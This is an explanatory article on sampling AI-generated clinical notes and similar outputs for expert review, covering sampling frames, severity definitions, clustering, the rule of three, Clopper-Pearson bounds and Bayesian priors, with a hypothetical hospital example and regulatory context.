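# Sampling generated output for expert review in high-stakes deployments

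## What review samples are for

Hospitals use generative AI to draft clinical notes and summaries, and law firms, banks and public bodies use it for letters, reports and decisions. The volume soon exceeds what qualified people can read, so for quality control these organisations have experts check a sample of outputs against the source material. They use the findings to correct mistakes or to judge the outputs that nobody read. An output here means one piece of generated work that reaches a user or a record, such as a draft note or a decision to renew a prescription.

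Testing before launch reduces the need for expert review but does not remove it. Danielle Bitterman, a radiation oncologist who studies language models, made this point to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (2024). She observed that an exam question about how a drug works has a clear correct answer, while a patient's question about hot flushes during cancer treatment has few or no agreed answers to score against. The software also changes after launch. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Arnold & Porter's summary of the FDA's recent thinking, lists changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails as ways a generative device can evolve. Results from before launch may therefore not fully describe the product in use.

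### How review differs from the user's own check

A doctor normally reads a generated note before signing it, and a lawyer reads a generated letter before sending it, to make sure that one document is right. Expert review of a sample usually comes later. Someone other than the user checks the output against a written definition of an error and records the result even when nothing is wrong, because nobody can calculate an error rate without counting the clean outputs. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose before signing the note protects the patient, but the error goes uncounted unless the software logs the edit.

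The user's check also misses errors. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without assessing it critically. Bitterman writes in a set of slides, "Cannot rely only on human oversight", and adds that small distortions may be more dangerous than complete fabrications because readers find them harder to spot. Neither source measures how many severe errors users miss. Joyce and colleagues drew on a workshop and on conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, and Bitterman was giving an expert's overview. Hospitals therefore have good reason to doubt the user's signature as a safeguard, but they do not know from these sources how many severe errors get past it. A review sample can help them estimate that number.

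Ordinary incident reporting can miss errors made by AI tools. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families have traditionally been early detectors of harm, but they often cannot see that an AI tool played any part in their care. Staff may also be unaware of the tool's role, or may attribute the event to something else. An error that the software repeats across many departments can look to each doctor like an isolated mistake. Reviewers who read notes from all the departments have a better chance of seeing the pattern.

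Joyce and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the team overseeing a tool share no members with the team that deployed it. The organisation must also decide whether the experts read the software's draft or the note the doctor signed. Reviewing the draft measures the software alone, but reviewing the signed note measures the software and the doctor together, so a low error rate may be due in large part to the doctor.

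### A hospital group with 20,000 notes a month

A hypothetical hospital group uses software that generates 20,000 notes a month. The group sorts the notes by risk before anyone reviews them.

| Group of notes | Notes a month | Severe-error rate | Notes with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Medium risk | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Routine | 12,000 | 0.033% | 4 |
| All notes | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

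A severe error is one that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Omitting a drug allergy from a note would probably qualify, but misspelling a street name would not. The hospital has to settle the definition before review starts, because reviewers who already know the results can easily change what counts as severe, even without any bad intent. The definition uses "could" to include errors that somebody caught in time. Similarly, the usual definition of a patient safety event, set out by Joyce and colleagues, covers events that could have harmed a patient as well as those that did.

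The population is everything the hospital wants to draw a conclusion about, here all 20,000 notes of the month. The sample is the set of notes that experts read. The error rate is the share of notes with a severe error, here 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%. A real hospital would not know the two right-hand columns of the table. It would see only the sample results, so it also needs an upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated level of confidence. With a one-sided 95% bound, if the true rate were above the bound, a sample would have so few errors less than 5% of the time.

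One review takes 6 minutes. Reviewing every note would take 2,000 hours a month, but the group has 100 reviewer hours, enough for 1,000 reviews. Suppose for now that reviewers recognise every severe error in the notes they read.

In a simple random sample, every note has the same chance of review. Reviewers who read 5% of the notes find, on average, 5% of the severe errors, which here means one error. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that all 1,000 sampled notes are free of severe errors is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. (The exact figure is 36% when sampling without repeats from 20,000 notes, 20 of which contain severe errors.) In more than a third of months, then, the reviewers spend 100 hours and find no severe errors, although the records contain 20.

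A manager can easily make the serious mistake of treating a month with no errors in 1,000 reviews as proof of safety. The upper bound on the error rate is still about 0.3%, which would mean 60 bad notes a month. If the software performs identically every month, with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, then 37% of months produce no errors in the sample and another 37% produce exactly one, which gives the right rate. The remaining 26% produce two or more, which makes the rate look at least twice as high as it is.

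### Estimating, finding and noticing a change

Whether 1,000 reviews are used well depends on what the hospital wants from them. It may want to estimate the error rate, find and correct individual errors, or notice changes in the rate. Each of these aims favors a different sample.

To estimate a rate for all the notes, every note, including the routine ones, needs a known chance of selection. The simple random sample meets this condition. About 600 of its 1,000 reviews go to routine notes, among which reviewers should expect to find 0.2 errors, and only about 100 go to the high-risk notes. This is an inefficient way to find errors, but it gives a sound description of the whole month because the selection doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the problems are.

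To find errors, reviewers should instead concentrate on the notes most likely to contain them. If the hospital spent all 1,000 reviews on high-risk notes, it would read half of those notes and expect to find five severe errors instead of one. It could then correct five patients' records, and the five examples might show what tends to go wrong, but the other 15 severe errors would remain. The hospital would also learn nothing about the other 18,000 notes, which contain half of the month's severe errors. Five errors in 1,000 reviews is a rate of 0.5%, and a board that mistook this for the rate across all notes would think the software was five times worse than it is.

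To notice a change, the hospital needs to compare samples drawn in the same way, under the same definition of a severe error, every week or month. If reviewers concentrate on discharge summaries in March and on clinic letters in April, a difference between the months may reflect only that switch. The samples also need to be frequent. Bitterman lists among the risks of these models that developers may update them without users knowing, and a yearly sample could leave a bad update in place for many months.

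Small counts make it hard to detect a change in the rate of severe errors. Suppose an update doubles the hospital's rate from 20 notes with severe errors a month to 40. A simple random sample of 1,000 notes would then contain two of them on average, but 14% of such samples would contain none, and 41% would contain at most one. Even finding two would be weak evidence of a change, because about a quarter of monthly samples would contain two or more at the old rate. A hospital with only 100 hours for review will therefore rarely detect a doubling from a single month's count. It can pool several months, or track milder errors, which are more common, in the hope that they rise and fall with the severe ones.

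One programme can pursue all of these aims, but it has to divide the same 100 reviewer hours among them. A hospital that has not decided how to divide the hours tends to get a sample that serves none of the aims well. The decision is easier to defend if the hospital writes it down before drawing the first sample.

### What rules and guidance ask of deployers

In the European Union, Article 26 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, sets out the relevant duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system rather than build it. These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, a legal category unrelated to the high-risk notes in the example. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system based on its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must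 keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. They must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. The article does not mention sampling.

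None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date covers uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and the later date covers medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission is to issue guidelines, so more concrete guidance on monitoring may follow.

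American hospitals have voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. That guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), recommends that hospitals monitor each tool in proportion to its risk, based on how close it is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performed badly. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions should get more frequent checks, while periodic checks are enough for administrative and documentation tools. The section on monitoring doesn't specify how many outputs to check or how often.

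That advice ranks whole tools, which is a weakness for a hospital like the one in the example. Its note-drafting software would fall into the lighter category because it is a documentation tool, yet one in 200 of its high-risk notes contains an error that could seriously harm someone. Ranking the notes as well as the tools would direct more attention to the high-risk ones.

The Joint Commission has since turned the guidance into a voluntary certification. It launched in June 2026 and recognises effective monitoring and safety evaluation, among other things (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). In August, Hughes (2026) reported the first award (*Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*).

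The FDA comes closest to naming the practice. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative medical devices, and Arnold & Porter list "periodic sample-based clinician review" among the options it describes for monitoring devices already on the market, along with repeated benchmark tests and checks for declining performance. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring after it, and how to divide that monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals. If it did accept more uncertainty, review samples would supply some of the evidence that now comes from trials before approval. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that it will, because in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

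The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding, and the agency's page for it describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not say how much testing or monitoring each level of risk requires, and that formal policy may be months or years away. Lenz notes that the agency asked the public to suggest sample sizes for clinical testing before approval. According to Joyce and colleagues, many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so even a final policy might not cover the hospital's notes. Utah has been more specific for AI prescription renewals, with reviews in phases, but most deployers will have to choose a sample size themselves and be able to explain it.

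## Choosing what to count and drawing a random sample

A sample size means little until a hospital has settled what it is sampling. Before the group in the example decides how many notes to read, it needs a list of every note, a rule for what counts as one item, a written severity scale, a random draw that someone else could repeat, and a rule against replacing difficult notes. A larger sample does not fix mistakes in these steps. If the list leaves out one clinic, increasing the sample from 500 notes to 5,000 will not add any from that clinic.

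### Listing every output

The sampling frame is the complete list of outputs from which the hospital draws its sample. In the example, it has 20,000 rows, one for each note the software generated that month. Each row gives the time, clinic, doctor and a link to the saved draft. The software's log is usually a better source than the medical record, which may hold only the notes that doctors kept.

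Financial auditors have a similar problem. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires in its audit-sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor who suspects omitted items sample from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can sample shipping documents, because those sales won't appear in the sales ledger. A hospital can similarly check its appointment system for consultations that have no note in the log.

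The list should also show the software version, if the vendor discloses it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, products that draft a note from the conversation between doctor and patient. They could not get a version number for any of the products, so they could only date their 565 notes, which came from two periods about six weeks apart.

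### Sentences, notes and conversations

The unit of review is what the hospital counts as one item when it states a rate. One large annotation study shows that the choice of unit can change the rate more than twentyfold.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 clinical notes sentence by sentence on an annotation platform called CREOLA. Two doctors compared each note with the consultation transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning something the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 84 of these as major because they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

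But doctors sign whole notes, and these notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence independently has probability p of containing a hallucination, a note of k sentences has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of containing at least one. With p = 0.0147 and k = 28.9, that probability is about 35%.

| Way of counting | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% | 0.65% |
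| Average number per note | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Share of notes with at least one, if sentences are independent | 35% | 17% |

The last row assumes that every sentence carries the same risk and that errors occur independently. The first assumption doesn't hold. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, and one of them, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. When errors cluster like this, fewer notes contain one than the formula predicts. Given the published totals, the number of notes with a major hallucination could be anywhere from a handful to 84 (19% of the notes).

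None of these figures is a rate for software in use. The experiments mostly used GPT-4 on the same mock consultations, and some set-ups did worse than the initial one. Every author worked for a company with its own note-drafting product.

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, counted errors per summary instead. They studied ChatEHR, a tool that lets Stanford clinicians question a language model about a patient's record. They took 1,649 conversations from a 10% sample of those between September and December 2025. These conversations contained 2,387 responses, 719 of them summaries. The average summary had an estimated 0.73 hallucinations (claims that nothing in the retrieved record supported) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted the record).

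These estimates came from an automated method that cut each summary into short pieces, found the most similar passages in the patient's record and asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether those passages supported every fact. The averages include both harmless and dangerous errors. Shah and colleagues do not say how they selected the 10%. The figures of 0.73 per summary and 1.47% of sentences do not show that one tool is safer than the other, because the two teams used different units, judges and source material.

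The ChatEHR figures also show that unsupported claims clustered in some summaries. If the claims had fallen at random, at an average of 2.33 per summary, about 32% of summaries would have had none or one. The actual share was 50%. A hospital therefore cannot work out from the average per output alone how many outputs are affected.

Double counting can also distort an average. Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 findings in their 565 notes, an average of about 1.1 per note, but the same mistake had often turned up in several searches. By one grouping, there were about 265 distinct errors, or about 0.5 per note. The share of notes with at least one finding, 177 of 565 or 31%, is the same however the team groups the duplicates.

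Omissions need a different denominator, because a missing fact is not in any sentence of the note. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions against the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts and found 1,712 (3.45%), of which 286 were major. Major omissions were slightly rarer than major hallucinations as a share of sentences (0.58% against 0.65%) but more than three times as common per note (0.64 against 0.19), because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

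For the hospital group, the most useful unit to count is a note with at least one severe error, judged against the recording or transcript, because the note is what the doctor signs and what somebody has to correct. Counting sentences instead would lower the group's rate from 0.1% to roughly 0.003%, even though the same 20 notes would be dangerous. Reviewers can still record each error separately so the hospital learns what went wrong. They can also link notes by patient, since one missing allergy may recur in several of a patient's notes.

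### Fixing the severity scale

Fox and colleagues measured how much the review standard alone can change a result. They had one AI model review the same 1,295 possible errors, drawn from 115 notes, under two sets of instructions. When they told it to reject a possible error wherever it could defend doing so, 27.8% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, 96.5% did.

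This experiment tested an AI reviewer, so it does not show how much a change of wording would affect human experts' judgments. But people do seem able to judge differently from the strict standard. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 13 possible errors that their AI panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors.

A hospital needs a definition that separates severe errors from minor ones, with examples close to the line. Asgari and colleagues counted an error as major if it could change diagnosis or management, which is a workable start. Reviewers could try the definition on a few dozen notes outside the sample, discuss the ones they disagree about and add their decisions to the written rules. The rules should then stay fixed for the whole sample. If the hospital changes them later, it will need to review some of the old notes again under the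 new rules to compare the new error rate with an old one.

### Drawing the notes and keeping to the draw

Once the list is final, a script can give every row a random number, sort the rows by that number and take the first 1,000. Each note then has a 5% chance of selection, called its inclusion probability. The hospital should save the list, the script and the seed, which is the starting value that makes a random-number generator repeat its sequence. An outsider can then rerun the draw and check that it selects the same notes.

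Taking every 20th note from a random starting point also works in most cases, and the PCAOB counts this as random-based selection. It can fail when the list has a regular pattern. If a clinic sees 20 patients a day and the list follows the appointment book, the sample might contain only the first patient of each morning. For some tests the PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a formal method. A hospital should not use it to estimate a rate, because it can't calculate a valid interval without knowing each note's chance of selection.

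Someone who isn't a clinician can draw the sample. According to the *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ* from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), an organisation that reviews a provider's claims under such an agreement must assign people who know statistical sampling to design and select the sample, and people who know the programme's rules to review it. Dividing the work this way would stop a hospital's reviewers from choosing which notes they review.

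A hospital also has to draw the sample while the recordings and transcripts still exist. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, report that the vendor in their study deleted both after 30 days. In the rollout described in Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, the organisation keeps no audio. Without audio, reviewers can compare a note with the transcript, if it was saved, but they cannot tell whether the software misheard the patient. If a hospital with a 30-day limit draws its sample at the end of the month, the recordings of the earliest notes will be deleted almost immediately afterwards. Drawing weekly and saving the recordings and transcripts for the selected notes avoids this, if privacy rules allow it.

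Some selected notes will be hard to review, perhaps because the consultation lasted an hour or the doctor used an interpreter. Reviewers under time pressure will want to replace these notes with easier ones, but that will probably make the measured error rate too low, because the harder notes may contain more errors. Providers in the study by Harvey and colleagues, for example, reported problems with consultations in languages other than English.

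A note that reviewers cannot check at all should stay in the results. When auditors test whether staff followed a required procedure, the PCAOB tells them to ordinarily count an item they cannot check as a failure. When errors are rare, a few such items can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose the hospital selects 1,000 notes, finds one severe error and cannot check 10 notes because their recordings are missing. The severe error rate in the sample lies between 0.1%, if none of the 10 has a severe error, and 1.1%, if all of them do. The hospital should publish both figures and try to recover the missing recordings, because the 990 notes it has checked cannot narrow that range.

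Replacing a sampled item is reasonable only when the review does not apply to it. The Australian audit-sampling standard, published by the AUASB, allows replacement in that case. For the hospital, one such item would be a test note that an engineer wrote about an imaginary patient. The hospital should then review the next note in the saved random order and record the reason for the replacement.

### Two pilots in which physicians judged their own notes

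A pilot at the University of California, Davis shows how skipping these steps affects a result. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The software drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians evaluated 356 of them (4.7%).

The physicians looked for information that the software had wrongly included, left out or invented, and for bias. They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (possible serious and imminent harm if uncorrected). Omissions were the most common problem, found in 64 notes (18%), followed by hallucinations in 41 and wrong inclusions in 33. Four notes showed bias. The physicians rated 23 errors 4 or 5, in 19 notes (5.3% of those evaluated).

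If the 356 notes were a simple random sample, the two-sided 95% interval for the share of notes with an error rated 4 or 5 would run from 3.4% to 8.2% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The one-sided upper bound would be about 7.7%. Across all 7,545 notes, the two-sided interval would correspond to about 260 to 620 notes with such an error.

That calculation is not justified, because nobody drew the notes at random from the full list. The project team asked each physician to evaluate 10 drafts on each of two days within a three-week period. Taylor and colleagues do not describe a random method for choosing the days or the notes. Despite repeated reminders, most physicians evaluated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and about 43% of the 620 requested evaluations were never submitted. If physicians skipped evaluations on their busiest days, and the software did worse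 on those days, the true rate could lie above the whole interval. It could also lie below the interval if physicians were more likely to fill in the form after noticing a mistake.

The number of notes each physician evaluated also had little to do with how much they used the software. One physician generated 10 notes in the pilot and another generated 809, yet the median number evaluated was 11, and half the physicians evaluated between about 9 and 13. Heavy users' notes therefore made up a much smaller share of the sample than of the 7,545 notes. Analysts could correct for this by weighting each physician's results, but weighting would not make up for the notes that physicians chose to skip.

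The physicians' ratings add another uncertainty. Each physician rated drafts of their own consultations, typically within about four hours, using memory and clinical judgment. Being present at the visit helps a physician notice what is missing, but the ratings had no common standard. One physician gave a 3 to a false statement that a patient took methadone, and another gave a 4 to a false statement that a patient had diabetes. The cut-off for severe errors matters because physicians rated 36 errors at 3, and counting those as severe would raise the total from 23 to 59.

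The pilot is good evidence that the scribe sometimes produced dangerous drafts, and its examples show what to look for. The 5.3% rate describes only the 356 evaluated notes, which physicians judged for their own patients. It is about 50 times the rate of one note in 1,000 in the hypothetical hospital group, so a real hospital should not assume that its severe errors are that rare.

Harvey and colleagues used a similar method at the Hawaii Pacific Health Medical Group, where 79 providers completed a three-month trial and generated more than 25,600 notes. The providers audited 494 of their own notes, about 1.9%. The researchers call these "random notes" but do not describe the selection method. They acknowledge that self-auditing is prone to bias, and assessing note quality was not the main purpose of their study.

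The Hawaiian results are even harder to turn into a rate of severe errors, because providers did not grade the potential harm of each error. They rated 86.6% of the notes 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 82.5% for thoroughness, but a long note with one wrong dose might earn a 4 for accuracy, while a note full of harmless slips might earn a 2. Both teams wanted to learn quickly whether a product was usable, and self-review serves that purpose because it takes little time. The Davis physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter an evaluation.

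### Common faults in the list and the draw

Four faults are easy to miss because they don't change how the spreadsheet of results looks. The table applies each fault to the hospital group, whose true rate is 20 severe errors in 20,000 drafts, or 0.1%.

| Fault | Example | Rate the sample would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outputs | One clinic's 1,000 high-risk notes, with 5 severe errors, never reach the log | 0.079% |
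| Discarded drafts | Doctors delete 400 poor drafts, including 5 with severe errors, and the list omits them | 0.077% |
| Convenience picks | Reviewers read only routine notes because they are short | 0.033% |
| Reviewing the edited note | Doctors correct 12 of the 20 errors before signing | 0.040% |

Each example makes the software look safer than it is. Convenience samples can also make it look less safe, for instance when colleagues forward the notes that annoyed them.

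Outputs are often missing because of ordinary technical problems. In the Davis pilot, the vendor could supply the percentage of words that physicians had changed for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. None of the 960 came from dermatology, endocrinology, or obstetrics and gynaecology, so a sample drawn from them would have left out all three specialties.

Discarded drafts belong on the list because they reached a user. A doctor who finds a draft useless may delete it and type the note by hand, which keeps the software's worst drafts out of the medical record. The hospital needs the software to save each draft before anyone can edit or delete it.

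The 0.04% in the last row is a poor measure of the software because doctors vary so much in how heavily they edit. Among the Davis physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If the hospital reviewed only signed notes, the rate could rise because doctors had become less careful, even though the software hadn't changed. Saving both the draft and the signed note lets reviewers judge the draft first and then check whether the doctor corrected the errors they found.

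### When notes come from the same physicians

Suppose the hospital group has several hundred doctors and, to make the recordings easier to collect, picks 50 doctors at random and then 20 random notes from each. It still reviews 1,000 notes, but it learns less than it would from 1,000 notes drawn individually from all the doctors' notes. One doctor's notes tend to share a specialty, a template and a way of speaking. Because of this similarity, which statisticians call clustering, the 20th note from one doctor adds less information than the first note from another.

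The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the notes from one doctor are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than notes from different doctors, and 1 if each doctor's notes either all contain an error or all lack one. Let m be the number of notes per doctor and σ² the variance of a single note's result. The variance of the sum of one doctor's results is mσ² for the notes themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² for the resemblance between pairs of notes. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the doctor's average:

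(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 20 notes per doctor and ρ = 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The sample of 1,000 notes therefore gives about as much information as 1,000 / 1.95 ≈ 513 independent notes. If reviewers found no severe errors, the upper bound would be roughly 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

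The loss depends on how the hospital spreads its reviews. The table shows the number of independent notes that 1,000 reviewed notes are worth.

| Doctors × notes each | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 5 | 962 | 833 | 714 |
| 100 × 10 | 917 | 690 | 526 |
| 50 × 20 | 840 | 513 | 345 |
| 10 × 100 | 503 | 168 | 92 |

A hospital has to estimate ρ from its own data, which is hard when errors are rare. The audit by Fox and colleagues offers a rough guide, although its clusters were consultations, with about four notes each. The 95% interval for the share of notes with an error was 27.6% to 35.3% when they treated the notes as independent, and 27.0% to 35.6% when they allowed for clustering. Squaring the ratio of the widths gives a design effect of about 1.25, which implies a ρ of about 0.08. For severe errors, ρ could be much smaller, or larger if one faulty template affected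 all of a doctor's notes.

Clustering would also widen the Davis interval. The 356 notes came from at most 30 physicians, because the only endocrinologist evaluated none, or about 12 notes per physician. At ρ = 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 231 independent notes, and the interval would run from 3.1% to 9.0%. This correction accounts only for the similarity between notes from the same physician, not for self-selection.

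A simple random sample from the full list of 20,000 notes avoids the problem when the aim is to estimate that month's rate. The sample may include several notes from the same doctor, but each note is chosen without regard to who wrote it, so the ordinary formulas hold. The hospital should therefore sample by doctor only if collecting notes from a few doctors saves more time than the extra reviews take. At 20 notes per doctor and ρ = 0.05, it would need 1,950 reviews, from about 98 doctors, to match the precision of 1,000 notes drawn from the full list. If the 1,950 notes came from only 50 doctors, they would give about the same precision as 672 independent notes.

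## How many outputs to review

The number of notes a hospital should review depends mainly on the error rate it wants to rule out, and much less on how many notes it produces. The calculations here assume a simple random sample from a complete list, and reviewers who recognise every severe error in the notes they read. A sample drawn doctor by doctor would need more reviews because of clustering.

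### When reviewers find no severe errors

Suppose a share p of all notes contain a severe error. A randomly chosen note is free of severe errors with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen notes are all free of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

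p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, when n is above 30. The rule slightly overstates the bound. After 30 clean reviews it gives 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%, and after 1,000 it gives 0.3%, while the exact figure is 0.299%.

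Solving the same equation for n gives the number of reviews a hospital needs, as long as none of them finds a severe error.

| Rate to rule out | Reviews needed, with no severe error found | Reviewer hours at 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,996 |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many reviews. With its 100 reviewer hours a month, the hospital group would need three months of clean reviews to show that its rate is below 0.1%, and about two and a half years to show that it is below 0.01%.

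*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) reaches the same figure of 2,995 for a different task, that of showing that a detector of AI-written text raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of documents. The 95% means that if many hospitals ran such audits, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than their true rate. The paper also warns that the bound does not give the probability that the true rate is below 0.1%, and does not predict that the next batch will be clean.

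A count of zero also depends on the definition of a severe error. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, a benchmark study of several models, none of 804 graded answers to clinical cases met the definition of a dangerous recommendation, so the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.37%. However, 105 of the same answers contained a critical error by the study's definition, and 10 of them missed a red flag, a warning sign that needs urgent attention. If a hospital counted missed red flags as severe, the bound would be about 2.1%.

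### When reviewers find one or more

Finding an error raises the bound but does not ruin the sample. If reviewers find k errors in n notes, the upper bound is the value of p at which they would find k or fewer only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, called exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. With k = 0 it reduces to the equation for a clean sample. Larger k requires a computer, and the Excel formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). When errors are rare, the bound for a given k is close to a fixed number divided by n.

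| Severe errors found | Upper bound is about | Bound after 1,000 reviews | Notes a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.30% | 60 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.47% | 95 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.63% | 126 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 0.77% | 155 |

Even if the hospital group's sample of 1,000 outputs contains one severe error, matching the true rate of 0.1%, the group can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.47%, nearly five times the true rate.

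Most introductory courses teach a formula for the upper bound that adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. This formula is unreliable when reviewers find few errors or none. With no errors, the standard error and the upper bound are both zero. With one error in 1,000 outputs, the upper bound is 0.26%, which is lower than the correct bound for 1,000 outputs with no errors. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) therefore recommends the exact binomial calculation whenever an emergency-medicine study records few adverse events or none.

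Taylor and colleagues report that in the California pilot, physicians gave the highest severity rating to hallucinations in three of the 356 notes (0.8%). If the notes had been a random sample, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 2.2%.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A hospital that only wants to know how high the error rate could be needs a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of being wrong on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher. If n reviews find no errors, that limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, or about 3.7/n.

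For 1,000 cases without an event, Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives an upper limit of 0.37%, using the two-sided convention. The one-sided limit is 0.30%, and both are called "95%" limits. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a hospital needs 2,995 reviews without an event under the one-sided convention and 3,688 under the two-sided one.

Published tables do not always make clear whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. FDA's *sampling plans*, a set of tables for inspectors who check manufacturers' records, call for 11 records to keep the upper limit on the violation rate at 30% when the inspector finds no violations. A one-sided 95% bound would require only nine. Eleven matches the two-sided convention, but the heading gives only the confidence level, .95.

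The lower end of the interval is less useful for rare errors. It is always zero when reviewers find no errors, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that getting it above zero can take an extremely large sample when harmful outputs are rare. The remaining calculations here therefore use only a one-sided upper bound.

### What a prior adds and costs

These bounds use only the current sample, but a hospital may also have earlier evidence, such as a review of thousands of notes from the same software last year. In Bayesian statistics, the hospital can include this evidence in a prior, a probability distribution for the error rate that it chooses before seeing the new sample. A common choice is the beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is equivalent to having already seen a errors in a + b notes. After r errors in n new reviews, the parameters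 become a + r and b + n − r.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much an informative prior can lower the upper bound. In their example, radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. They then used a prior that assumed the new agent was probably about as safe as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%, and the upper bound fell to 0.11%. Most of that reduction came from the prior, because 167 patients provide little evidence by themselves.

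A prior meant to represent ignorance does not avoid the problem. For 1,000 clean notes, a uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives a bound of 0.30%, and the equally standard Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) gives 0.19%. Winkler and his co-authors add that both priors are unrealistic for rare events, since each puts half its probability on error rates above 50%.

An informative prior can also be wrong. Suppose the hospital group uses last year's reviews to set a prior worth one severe error in 1,000 notes. A clean sample of 1,000 now gives a bound of 0.15% instead of 0.30%, as if reviewers had read twice as many notes. If a software update has doubled the true rate to 0.2%, the sample still has about a 14% chance of being clean, and the hospital group would then report a bound below the true rate. The exact bound would never be too low here, because even a clean sample gives 0.30%. A prior can therefore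 safely reduce the number of reviews only if the new notes resemble the old ones, and a hospital that uses one should publish the exact bound next to it.

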